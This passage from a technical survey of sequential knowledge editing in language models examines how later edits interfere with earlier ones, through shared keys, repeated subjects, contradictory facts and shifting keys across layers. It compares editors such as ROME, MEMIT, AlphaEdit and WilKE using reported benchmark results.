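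Such results show that overlapping keys alone don't make rapid loss inevitable. For edits about different subjects, most of the rapid loss in earlier experiments evidently came from the update rule or from targets computed on a damaged model.

But remembering earlier keys isn't enough when keys overlap much more. Liu, Liu and Li compared keys taken from the last token of the subject with those taken from the last token of the prompt. Because the prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", prompts about unrelated subjects then have very similar keys. The table shows the percentage of successful CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B.

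| Source of the key | Earlier keys in the rule | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the prompt | No | 26.3 | 0 |
| End of the prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| End of the subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| End of the subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |

Adding the earlier keys helped in both cases, but with keys from the end of the prompt it only postponed the collapse. A plausible reason is that the step needed to separate two keys grows without limit as their overlap approaches 1, so a rule that also penalises large changes has to leave one of the edits unsatisfied.

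### Leakage from an approximate null space

AlphaEdit's projection protects ordinary facts only approximately. Ordinary keys have small components even in the directions it treats as unused, so each edit slightly changes their values. Liu, Liu and Li call this *knowledge leakage* and measure it as the norm of (W − W₀)K₀, where the columns of K₀ are ordinary keys. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, leakage under AlphaEdit kept growing and often exceeded that of plain MEMIT, which has no projection.

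Wang and colleagues tested the projection on its own. They removed the earlier edits' keys from AlphaEdit's rule and required LLaMA-3 to answer correctly only about the newest fact. The model's scores on general language tasks fell to almost zero, and it completed a prompt about the language Karl Lachmann spoke with a jumble of brackets and place names. This suggests that the projection alone does not keep AlphaEdit stable.

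Restoring the terms for ordinary keys that AlphaEdit drops as negligible brought the scores nearly back to their original level, with MMLU at 0.548 compared with 0.562 before editing. One of the restored terms measures how far the values of ordinary keys have drifted from the original ones, so each new update partly repairs the drift from previous updates. Without this term, AlphaEdit does not repair the drift, and small errors accumulate.

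Liu, Liu and Li's editor, BetaEdit, modifies AlphaEdit in two ways. It restores a penalty on changes at ordinary keys, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projection so that it also excludes directions used by earlier edits. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, 73 per cent of the edits worked on LLaMA3-8B and 79 per cent on Qwen3-4B. Removing either modification reduced success to zero on both models. The modifications made less difference on GPT-J, where 86 per cent of the edits worked with both and over 81 per cent with only one.

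Leakage alone can't explain collapse, even on LLaMA3-8B. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit uses the same kind of approximate projection and has no penalty for leakage, yet 93 per cent of its edits worked after 10,000 edits. A small leak per edit seems to cause collapse when errors also build up in other ways, for example when the editor computes new targets on a drifting model.

### Remembering only averages

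Some editors handle long sequences without storing any sum of earlier keys. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, trace the endurance of two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, to a shared step that they call *lifelong normalisation*. For each edit, these editors take the key and the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output, which indicates how the output should change. They join the two into one vector z and replace it with

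(z − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over all edits so far. UltraEdit then solves a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weight changes, while RLEdit first passes the normalised vector through a trained network.

Subtracting the mean removes the component that the edits share. Otherwise, the shifts this component causes at an old key would add up instead of cancelling. As edits accumulate, the estimate of the mean improves and less of the shared component remains. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected size of each update stays bounded and the updates for unrelated edits become orthogonal in expectation.

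The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Every edit has to be drawn independently from the same distribution, which rules out shifts over time in the kinds of facts that need changing. The changes in the average gradient from one step to the next also have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ma and colleagues argue that bounded updates help with this, and the drift of their running estimates did fall quickly and then stay low. But because the argument assumes that the model settles down, it can't fully explain why this happens. As with DeltaEdit, orthogonal updates can still shift an old value.

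After UltraEdit made 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a large collection of facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the correct answer for 69 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent before editing. A refined version called StableEdit, which first makes a few warm-up edits to estimate the averages, reached 72 per cent. All these runs used 100 edits per update. RLEdit did far worse in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which used one edit per update. Its success rate on LLaMA3-8B fell from 88 per cent after 300 CounterFact edits to zero after 6,000.

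Ma and colleagues also found that early edits can help later ones. They ran the second half of a sequence either after the first half or on a fresh model, and those edits worked better after the first half. If each edit used up space in the matrix, we would expect them to work worse. The result fits the idea that the averages take time to become accurate, but the comparison did not measure how well the early edits themselves survived.

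Their evidence that normalisation prevents forgetting is weaker than it appears. When they removed it from StableEdit on Mistral-7B, success on WikiBigEdit fell from 78.9 to 39.13 per cent, which they describe as a collapse. But the unedited model scores 39.14 per cent, and the two models' scores for paraphrases and unrelated questions are also almost identical, so the edits almost certainly never took effect. Without normalisation, the updates were apparently too small to change anything, so the test could not show whether the edits would have been forgotten.

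### Trimming updates afterwards

Another approach keeps the editor's formula but trims the weight change after the editor computes it. RECT keeps the largest entries of each update and sets the small ones to zero. PRUNE, as described earlier, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change. Neither method uses the keys of earlier edits, so neither can separate the harmless parts of an update from the parts that overwrite old facts.

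Liu and colleagues used RECT, PRUNE and two similar methods to trim the updates made by history-agnostic AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B. Trimming delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits, whereas including the keys from earlier edits extended the useful range to thousands. At full strength, some of these methods remove the whole update, so more trimming generally protects the model but weakens the new edit. Trimming also helped only slightly when applied to the history-regularised version. These results are consistent with their bounds, which show that trimming can make each update smaller but doesn't change how the total may grow with the number of edits.

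Liu, Liu and Li found a similar pattern with single CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. After 300 edits, success was 84 per cent with RECT and 88 per cent with PRUNE, compared with 99 per cent for MEMIT with earlier keys in its rule. After 5,000 edits, RECT and PRUNE were at zero and this version of MEMIT was at 87 per cent, but it also fell to zero by 10,000. According to Wang and colleagues, trimming makes hardly any difference when the underlying rule matches a batch, does not prevent failure when the rule doesn't match, and can add drift of its own.

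Other studies report larger gains from such additions. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) introduces SPHERE, which projects updates so that the rows of the weight matrix stay evenly spread in direction, and reports an average improvement of 16.41 per cent over the best competing method. In Liu and colleagues' test of four methods, however, SPHERE delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. Both results can hold because a method can beat its competitors after a given number of edits and still collapse soon afterwards. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) finds that two-stage methods such as RECT and SPHERE often protect unrelated facts but make the edits and their paraphrases less successful.

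*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) reports a stronger exception. NAS, its one-line addition to existing editors, delayed degradation more than fourfold on average and raised average success from 51.9 to 89.3 per cent. With one edit per update, NAS showed no clear degradation over all 20,877 CounterFact edits tested. A small modification can therefore sometimes let an editor make many more edits before it degrades, so the weak results for PRUNE and RECT shouldn't be generalised to every method that keeps the basic editor.

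## Later edits about the same subject or relation

The editors that kept most of their edits over 10,000 updates were tested on datasets in which few subjects occur twice. In practice, the same subject may need several edits, since someone who changes jobs may also move to another city, and may change jobs again a year later. Suppose an invented person, Clara Holm, works for Nokia, lives in Helsinki and is married to David Lind. A later edit can relate to an earlier one about her in four ways. The last column of the table assumes an editor such as ROME or MEMIT, which takes the key at the last token of the subject's name.

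| Later edit concerns | First edit | Second edit | What should hold afterwards | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another fact about the same subject | Clara works for Ericsson | Clara lives in Stockholm | Both | Nearly identical |
| The same relation for another subject | Clara works for Ericsson | Omar Reyes works for Bosch | Both | Different |
| The same fact | Clara works for Ericsson | Clara works for Bosch | Only the second | Nearly identical |
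| A fact that contradicts the first by implication | Clara's husband is Omar | Omar's wife is Maria | Only the second | Different |

### Several facts about one subject

The key comes from the end of the name, so the prompts "Clara Holm works for" and "Clara Holm lives in" give exactly the same key. The relation can affect the key only if it comes before the name, as in "The employer of Clara Holm is". When the keys are identical, the second edit adds its whole residual to the value at Clara's key.

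This need not destroy the first edit, because one value can encode many facts. Suppose Clara's value has two coordinates, and the model answers "Ericsson" when the first is above 0.6 and "Stockholm" when the second is above 0.6. The value starts at (0, 0), and the first edit changes it to (1, 0). ROME then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Stockholm". If the search ends at (1, 1), both edits hold. But it could also end at (0.3, 1), which loses the employer, because ROME's error term does not penalise that loss. Its only penalty is for changing how the model continues "Clara Holm is a".

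*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such losses happen. Its benchmark, S2RKE, draws on the public knowledge base YAGO and contains 22,064 edits about 4,503 subjects. Each subject has at least three edits and 4.9 on average, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. People have the most edits, averaging 9.6 each. Some edits change numbers or dates, such as a person's height or year of death.

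A pilot experiment with MEMIT on GPT-J compared one, two and three edits per subject while keeping the total number of CounterFact edits the same. Edits succeeded less often as the number per subject rose, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects and perplexity hardly changed, so general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

They then used S2RKE to test six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. In some runs all the edits concerned one subject, and in others each edit had a different subject. ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored much lower when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN, which adjusts individual neurons that seem to express a fact, scored about the same either way. However, these three were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

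A further test shows that later edits can cause the loss. Duan and colleagues compared sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences where they did not, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one concerned the same subject. When they made just two edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit worked much less often than when the subjects differed. The same thing happened when MEMIT made both edits in one batch, so a shared key is enough to make an edit fail more often even when neither edit comes later.

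Fine-tuning and MEND may not be as harmless as the S2RKE results suggest. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 edits for LLaMA3-8B and paired each with two facts that should have stayed the same, one about the edited subject and one about an unrelated subject. With fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and AlphaEdit, the fact about the edited subject was more likely to change. The model had learned these facts in its original training, but an earlier edit about the same subject probably faces the same risk.

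### Why a batch has the same problem

Suppose a batch contains n edits with the same key k and residuals r₁ to rₙ. Setting s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, MEMIT's formula changes the output at k by

s/(1 + ns) × (r₁ + … + rₙ).

The leading factor is always less than 1/n, so each edit gets less than 1/n of its intended change, plus the same share of every other edit's change. In Clara's case, the two targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best compromise is about (0.5, 0.5), which produces neither new answer. Spreading the change over several layers doesn't help much, because the residuals cancel once the output reaches the average of the targets.

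Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, isolated this effect by comparing two datasets of 100 facts. Both used the same 100 relations and the same answers, but in one every fact was about "John Smith", and in the other each fact had a different name. MEMIT's success rate hardly depended on the batch size when the names differed. When they were all the same, it dropped sharply in a batch of only two edits and was below 50 per cent in a batch of ten.

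They also varied the distance between keys by changing the wording. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompts of the form "John Smith's father is" had a distance of 0, because the relation follows the name. When the relation came first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the average distance was 10.5. Prompts about different people were about 26 apart. Fewer edits worked as the keys got closer together.

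Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, computes a single value for all the facts about one subject. It searches for the v that minimises

−Σ log P(oⱼ | s, rⱼ),

where the sum covers every new answer oⱼ for the subject s and relation rⱼ. In the example with Clara, this search can find (1, 1), which separate searches followed by averaging would miss. Dong and colleagues report success above 90 per cent at batch sizes where MEMIT's rate drops to about 50. With all 100 facts in one batch, the remedy helps much less. The table gives success rates in per cent.

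| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Fine-tuning, different subjects | Fine-tuning, one subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 73 | 67 |

MEMIT's true success rate with one subject may be even lower than these figures, because a model that has learned none of the new facts may still score around 25 per cent. This estimate comes from the scores of two other methods. PMET scored 23 to 26 per cent with one subject on all four models, and fine-tuning scored about the same on the Qwen models whether or not the subjects differed. In its one-subject runs, MEMIT left 98 to 100 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged, more than when its edits worked, which is consistent with the edits having barely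 changed the model.

MEMIT-Merge may be limited because one vector cannot hold 100 facts, or because the search fails to find a vector that can. The facts may also fit together badly, since Dong and colleagues took them from several real people and assigned them all to John Smith.

The remedy requires all of a subject's facts to be available at once. If the request to change Clara's city arrives a year after the one about her employer, an editor can compute a joint value only if it has kept the earlier request. DiKE, an editor by Zhang and colleagues, needs no such record. It uses a trained network to split the subject's hidden state into a part related to the fact being edited and a part that carries other facts about the subject. It then searches for a change to the first part only and penalises changes to the second. The key stays the same, but the value can change while losing less of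 what it already carried.

Rules that protect earlier edits don't remove the clash. If m earlier edits have the same key as a new one, the running sum contains m + 1 copies of kkᵀ, and each edited layer makes less than 1/(m + 1) of the change the new edit requires. When Clara's city changes after her employer, the value might move from (1, 0) only to (1, 0.5), which keeps Ericsson but fails to add Stockholm. An editor that measures the residual at each layer can make up part of the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that the batch-equivalent rule matches batch editing for any keys, so it also reproduces the poor compromise that batch editing produces when subjects repeat.

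### The same relation for another subject

Edits about Clara's and Omar's employers have different keys if the editor takes each key at the end of the person's name. Sharing a relation then seems to do little harm. CounterFact has only 32 relations, so a run of 10,000 edits uses each one about 300 times on average, and the best update rule still kept 91 per cent of the edits in such a run. Harm is still possible if many people receive similar new answers, because the shifts can add up.

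The danger is greater if the editor takes the key from the end of the prompt, because "Clara Holm works for" and "Omar Reyes works for" end in the same word. In the experiment by Liu, Liu and Li described earlier, LLaMA3-8B collapsed within 2,000 edits with such keys, even when the rule protected earlier edits. After 300 edits with these keys, success was 51 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 65 per cent on GPT-J, compared with 98 and 99 per cent with keys from the subject. LLaMA3-8B's general ability had already suffered after 300 edits, with an MMLU score of 49.5 compared with 60.1.

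This experiment did not separate edits with the same relation from edits with different relations whose prompts end the same way, so it shows only that similar keys in general cause harm. A proper test would keep the last word of the prompt fixed and vary only the relation.

Moving the key to the end of the prompt helps with repeated subjects because the hidden state there can reflect both Clara and the relation, so her employer and her city no longer need to have the same key. But it also makes prompts about different people harder to tell apart, and a long run of edits contains far more of these than prompts about the same person.

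### Editing the same fact again

When Clara moves from Ericsson to Bosch, the edit recording her new employer should overwrite the earlier one. ROME's formula works well here because both edits use the same key, and after the second edit the matrix returns exactly the new value for that key.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested pairs of edits to the same fact on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With ROME, the second answer was more probable than the first in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the second edit reduced the first answer's probability by 97 per cent on GPT2-XL and 94 per cent on GPT-J. With MEMIT, the reduction was 89 per cent on GPT-J but only 32 per cent on GPT2-XL, where much of the first edit remained. These scores compare only the two edited answers, so they don't show whether the model's answer from before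 either edit has returned.

*FAME* (2024) reports a much worse result. After only two edits to the same fact, accuracy fell substantially for every method except the paper's own, SKEME, which replaces entries in a structured knowledge base. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues compared only two answers, as CounterFact's efficacy test does.

One way to avoid leftovers from an old edit is to undo it first. *OneEdit* (2024) checks each request against a knowledge graph and caches the weight changes of past edits, so that it can roll back the old change before making the new one. The interference formula suggests that this rollback shifts the values of any edits made in between, unless their keys are orthogonal to the old edit's key. The residuals for those edits were computed with the old change in place, so the edits include a correction for it that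 is no longer needed.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) found that reversing edits by making further edits to restore the old answers was more likely to damage the remaining edits, particularly when many were reversed and subjects repeated.

An editor that protects earlier keys can have the opposite problem, because it also protects the outdated answer. When Clara changes employer a second time, the editor then makes only part of the requested change, and the batch-equivalent rule gives a value near the average of those for Ericsson and Bosch. With this rule, the editor can subtract the outdated pair from both running sums and solve again. That would remove the old edit without leaving the others wrongly corrected, but the editor has to recognise that the two requests concern the same fact.

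An edit that rightly replaces a current fact can also overwrite past ones. Clara's move to Bosch, for example, doesn't change where she worked in 2020. In *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a model was updated repeatedly through WISE on who was the richest person in the world, and it then gave the most recent answer whatever date the question specified. The amount of such damage may also depend on how the model was trained before editing. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) used each of ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ENCORE to make the same 60 updates to two 12-layer models with different pre-training, then tested the models on both other people's facts and the edited person's dated history. Every editor caused 50 to 63 per cent less forgetting in one of the models than in the other.

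### Does the old answer return?

Several experiments bear on whether an old answer such as Nokia can return, though they cover different situations. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) questioned edited models over several turns of dialogue. In 38 per cent of cases, the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and went back to the original. In another 22 per cent, it denied the new answer without settling on either. This happened after conversation about related facts, without any later edit, so testing only the edited prompt can overstate how completely an edit has replaced the old answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also recovered original answers after edits, so an edit can override a fact without erasing it.

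An edit can also disappear without the original answer coming back. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) followed edits through later fine-tuning. In one example, an edit had changed the answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". The model often replaced lost edits with a common word of the same kind, and it lost edits to rare words such as "Lecanorales" more readily than edits to words such as "English". Testing only for the original answer would miss part of the loss.

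Li and colleagues took questions with several correct answers, edited models to replace one correct answer with a false one, and then edited them again to restore the original. With ROME, the restored answer was more probable than the false one in over 99 per cent of cases. But across the two models and two sets of questions, 67 to 79 per cent of the other correct answers were less probable than before the first edit. With fine-tuning the figure was 74 to 97 per cent, and with MEMIT it was 50 to 72 per cent.

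When MEMIT used three correct answers as targets at once, the share fell below 5 per cent, but the edit itself became less reliable in some cases. On GPT-J, success fell from almost 100 to 80 per cent when the false answer had been unlike the correct ones. The remedy resembles MEMIT-Merge, since both search for one value that satisfies several facts.

### Edits that contradict each other

If one edit changes Clara's husband to Omar and a later edit changes Omar's wife to Maria, the first edit should no longer hold. But ROME writes the first edit at Clara's key and the second at Omar's, and its update formula doesn't account for the conflict between them. Protecting earlier keys would help preserve the first edit, and with it the contradiction.

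Li and colleagues tested thousands of pairs of contradictory edits. Some pairs involved reversed relations, like this marriage, and others depended on a third fact. For example, if Clara works for Ericsson, an edit that puts her workplace in Stockholm conflicts with a later one that moves Ericsson's offices to Oslo. The table shows their results for GPT-J, in per cent. "New fact wins" is the share of pairs in which the implied new fact became more probable than the old one, on the stricter of two scores. The other columns show how far the probability of a fact fell.

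| Editor | Reversed relation: new fact wins | Reversed relation: drop in old fact | Linked facts: new fact wins | Linked facts: drop in old fact | Linked facts: drop in the linking fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 97 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| MEND | 6 | 61 | 74 | 64 | 43 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 29 | 39 | 81 |
| MEMIT | 0 | −1 | 49 | 29 | 65 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the second edit barely changed the probability of the outdated marriage, as we would expect from edits at different keys. Fine-tuning made the outdated marriage much less probable, but the implied new marriage rarely overtook it. On linked facts, fine-tuning also reduced the probability of the linking fact, here Clara's job at Ericsson, by 90 per cent, although no edit targeted it. Fine-tuning's apparent success on linked facts may therefore come partly from losing the connection that made them contradictory.

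Storing facts outside the weights doesn't prevent this kind of error. *HyperPatch* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the sport of Ciudad de Murcia, a football club, to basketball. A simple knowledge graph adds the new sport but keeps the link to football. A model asked for the capital of the country where the club's sport began can then still follow that link to England and answer London. HyperPatch stores each statement as one unit and removes the outdated unit entirely.

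Other recent work suggests that part of the problem is that edits present new facts in isolation. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) found that models often gave a new fact and then denied it in favour of the old one. An unedited model also contradicted itself when it had to accept an isolated new fact, so damage from editing can't be the only cause. Explaining why the fact had changed reduced the contradictions.

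Contradictory edits can do less harm when each contains more text. In a small test, *FABLE* (2026), an editor for whole passages, taught Llama3-8B two different descriptions of the same subject in each of 100 cases. Scores were only slightly lower than with descriptions that did not conflict. The model reproduced the passages well but recalled only about half of the individual facts.

### What one edit per subject leaves untested

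A random sample of 1,000 CounterFact records contains only about three to six pairs with the same subject. Even if the earlier edit in every pair failed, the average success rate would fall by less than one percentage point. Some tests, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, deliberately exclude repeated edits. This is sensible for measuring unwanted forgetting, but it doesn't show whether a later edit can correct an earlier one.

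A benchmark that includes these cases needs to score each one differently. If the edit to Clara's city erases the earlier edit to her employer, the model has lost a fact it should have kept. If a second edit to her employer erases the first, the second edit has worked, although an ordinary retention matrix would count this as a loss. After a contradictory edit, the test has to cover the implied facts as well as the two edited prompts.

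Duan and colleagues' comparison of first and last edits is a good starting point because the first edit is equally old, and the model has received the same number of edits, whether or not the last edit shares its subject. Testing the first edit right after it is made would also confirm that it worked initially. Without such tests, a high score after 10,000 edits is weak evidence of how an editor would handle ten updates to one person's record.

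## Later edits in the same or earlier layers

The edits about Clara clash because they share a key. The model's answer depends on the matrix W and on the key k that reaches it. A later edit to W changes what W returns for k, which is the interference described earlier. A later edit to an earlier layer can change k itself, even if that edit is about someone else. W may still hold the original edit under the old key, but the model now looks it up with a different one.

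If later edits turn W into W′ and k into k′, the output changes by

W′k′ − Wk = (W′ − W)k + W′(k′ − k).

The first term on the right is the interference within the matrix, and the second is the effect of the shifted key.

The effect of a shifted key depends on the weights. In the earlier two-key example, the weights (1, −2) return 1 at k₁ = (1, 0) and −1 at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so both edits work. Suppose an edit in an earlier layer turns k₁ by about 11 degrees, to (0.98, 0.2). The same weights now return 0.58 for the first edit instead of 1. Before the second edit, W was (1, 0) and would have returned 0.98 at the shifted key. The large second weight needed to separate the two overlapping keys makes the first edit more sensitive to this shift. An update rule that protects earlier edits within a matrix can therefore leave them more exposed to changes in earlier layers.

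### How keys shift in layers 4 to 8

In Llama-3 8B, MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8. Suppose the first edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris and a later one changes Gazi University's to Glasgow. For the first edit, MEMIT searches for a hidden state after layer 8, at the last token of "Space Needle", that makes the model answer "Paris". It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 4 and recomputing the key at each one, to close the gap between the current hidden state and the target.

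The edit about Gazi University follows the same steps and changes all five matrices again. When someone then asks about the Space Needle, layer 4 receives the same key as before, since nothing below it has changed, but its matrix returns a slightly different value. The model adds this value to the hidden state, so layer 5 gets a different input. Attention can add to the difference, because the token "Space" has also passed through the altered layer 4. Layer 5 therefore looks up the fact using a shifted key and a matrix that the later edit has also changed. The error from layer 5 adds to the one from layer 4 and shifts the key for layer 6, and so on up to layer 8. The first edit survives if the hidden state after layer 8 is still close enough to its target.

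MEMIT measures the remaining gap only for the new edit, so it doesn't correct the errors this edit causes in earlier ones. AlphaEdit stores the keys of earlier edits, but this solves only part of the problem because each key is recorded at the time of its edit. Later edits to earlier layers can shift the keys in layers 5 to 8, so AlphaEdit may be protecting keys that the model no longer uses. ROME avoids shifted keys by writing every edit to the same layer.

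The evidence that keys shift is mostly indirect. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, MEMIT edits responded increasingly to each other's keys. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) plotted hidden states of Llama-2 7B before and after long runs of ROME and MEMIT edits, and the states after editing had visibly moved away from those before. Neither result shows how a particular edit's key changes over time, so it is unclear how many edits fail because their keys shifted.

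### Why batch equivalence needs fixed keys

Liu and colleagues prove that a sequence of edits can match a single batch when the keys and residuals are fixed, so their proof doesn't cover shifted keys. It applies to edits to one layer, or to several layers if each has its own targets that don't depend on the other layers. In their main runs of 10,000 edits, they treated the layers independently in this way.

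Even then, the guarantee covers the matrices but not the keys that the edited model uses. The matrix in layer 5 is exactly what a batch would produce from the stored keys, but layer 5 now receives its input from an edited layer 4, so the actual key can differ from the stored one. This can also happen with a single batch. The great majority of edits in those runs still worked, so the shifts in the keys were evidently too small to matter in most cases.

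Liu and colleagues also tested their rule with MEMIT's own procedure, in which each layer's keys and residuals depend on the layers below. They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B and computed the target at the last edited layer on either the original model or the current one. All results are percentages.

| Procedure | CounterFact, success | CounterFact, paraphrases | ZsRE, success | ZsRE, paraphrases |
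| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single batch | 92.1 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 |
| Sequence, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
| Sequence, targets from the current model | 93.8 | 48.1 | 98.3 | 89.9 |

With targets from the original model, sequential editing scored about 2.5 points lower than batch editing. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the running sums, which go out of date in every layer except the first as the layers below change. If they are right, the oldest edits should suffer most, because their stored keys are the most outdated. The results are averaged over all 10,000 edits, so they don't show whether older edits did worse.

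When targets were computed from the current model, sequential editing did better than batch editing on the original prompts, by 7 points on ZsRE. This can happen because batch editing minimises the squared error only for a given set of targets, and other targets may produce more correct answers. Targets computed from the current model also account for earlier changes to the lower layers.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, found the opposite. In their experiments, computing targets on the updated model badly damaged it over many rounds of editing, and computing them on the original weights prevented this. The results probably differ because targets computed on a damaged model pass the damage on. The rule used by Liu and colleagues kept the model mostly intact, so its current state was a sound basis for new targets.

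In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead search for the target at the first edited layer, then run it forward through the model to get the targets for the layers above. This makes the targets for one edit compatible with each other, but a later edit to the first layer can still change what the layers above receive.

### How much each layer changes

If lower layers change a lot, the keys above them have more opportunity to shift. The table adds detail to the norms given earlier for Qwen3-8B in the CounterFact run, which treated the layers independently:

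| Edits | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 170 | 177 | 181 | 182 | 191 |
| 4,000 | 188 | 182 | 184 | 186 | 199 |
| 7,000 | 202 | 186 | 187 | 189 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 189 | 189 | 192 | 214 |
| Total rise | 42 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 23 |

The pattern on ZsRE was almost the same, with rises of 40, 11, 6, 8 and 18. In both runs the first edited layer, layer 4, grew most, and the last grew second most. Layer 4 is also the only edited layer whose changes can affect the keys of all the others.

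The norms show that no matrix grew out of control, but they understate how much the matrices changed. If the changes to layer 4 after the first 1,000 edits were perpendicular to the weights already there, their norm would be about 127 (√(212² − 170²)), even though the norm of the matrix rose by only 42. On the same assumption, the changes to layer 6 would have a norm of about 54, although the norm of its matrix rose by only 8. The figures also start at 1,000 edits, so they leave out the effect of the first thousand.

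The norms also don't measure how far any key moved. The shift in the Space Needle's keys in the higher layers depends on how a change in layer 4 affects the tokens of that name, so a small change in one direction can move them more than a large change in another. The high success rate after 10,000 edits suggests that much of the growth in layer 4 did little harm to earlier edits.

Under ordinary MEMIT, the edited weights can grow far more. Li and Chu measured a norm of 117 in Llama-2 7B before editing and 122 after 100 edits, but 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. The largest single weight rose from 0.7 to about 200. After changes that large, the layers above almost certainly receive very different inputs than before, so a stored key is of little use.

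### Later edits that reuse the same weights

Edits within a single layer can also concentrate on the same few weights. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, a May 2026 study, is the source of the earlier finding that successive edits came to change the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. The researchers used MEND to make ten edits in a row to the image-and-text model BLIP2-OPT. For each edit, they found the weights that had changed most, then counted how many each pair of edits shared. They call the small set shared by the later edits the *edit core*.

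The researchers compared the directions of updates by measuring their cosine similarity. When an update is a residual times a key, the similarity of two updates equals the similarity of their residuals multiplied by that of their keys. A high positive value requires both similarities to be strongly positive or both strongly negative. In either case, the later edit pushes the earlier value further in the direction of the earlier edit's residual. Similarity declined only slowly as the distance between two edits grew, so even edits far apart in the sequence affected each other. The researchers link this to the forgetting they observed in the same run.

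Ten edits with one editor, MEND, are weak evidence for a general rule. MEND passes every gradient through the same trained network, which may itself make the updates similar. ROME and MEMIT compute updates differently, and measurements by Ma and colleagues suggested that ROME's updates mostly pointed in different directions over the first 100 edits.

The researchers' editor, M-ORE, can write only along a fixed set of perpendicular directions in the space of keys. To limit reuse, it keeps a running record of how strongly earlier inputs have used each direction and makes smaller updates along those used more. This resembles the rules that store a running sum of earlier keys, but it works in a much smaller space. M-ORE keeps a separate record for each edited layer because visual features are much larger than text features and would dominate a shared record.

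### Choosing a layer for each edit

Edits in different layers don't share a matrix, so they can't interfere within one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, introduced an editor that picks one layer for each edit. For every candidate layer, it computes the change δ that the layer's output would need, then chooses the layer with the smallest

‖δ‖ / (‖W‖ ‖k‖).

WilKE favours layers that respond strongly to the subject and need only a small change. Hu and colleagues made 1,024 edits and compared WilKE with ROME and MEMIT. Effectiveness measures success on the newest edit, and the two retention scores measure how well earlier edits survive. All figures are percentages.

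| Model | Editor | Layers changed per edit | Effectiveness | Retention scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | One, always the same | 15.8 | 12.2 and 7.9 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | Several, always the same | 92.5 | 6.6 and 6.6 |
| GPT2-XL | WilKE | One, chosen for the edit | 70.7 | 16.1 and 13.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | One, always the same | 28.7 | 10.9 and 5.8 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | Several, always the same | 32.1 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
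| GPT-J | WilKE | One, chosen for the edit | 71.3 | 19.1 and 8.5 |

WilKE retained earlier edits best, but all three editors lost most of them. On the first retention score, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of WilKE and ROME overlap for both models. WilKE's clearer advantage over ROME is that its new edits kept working.

Part of that advantage may come from avoiding a fault in ROME. Hu and colleagues found that certain edits made the norm of the edited layer jump, even when they were the first edit to a fresh model. They attributed this to editing the wrong layer for the fact. These edits look like the disabling edits that *Rebuilding ROME* traced to inconsistent keys in the code. Nine of the eleven facts Hu and colleagues list for GPT2-XL have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Xbox" or "Germany". Because no text comes before the subject, the key from the prompt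 alone could differ sharply from the averaged key. A rule that picks the layer needing the smallest relative change would avoid many of these jumps, whatever their cause.

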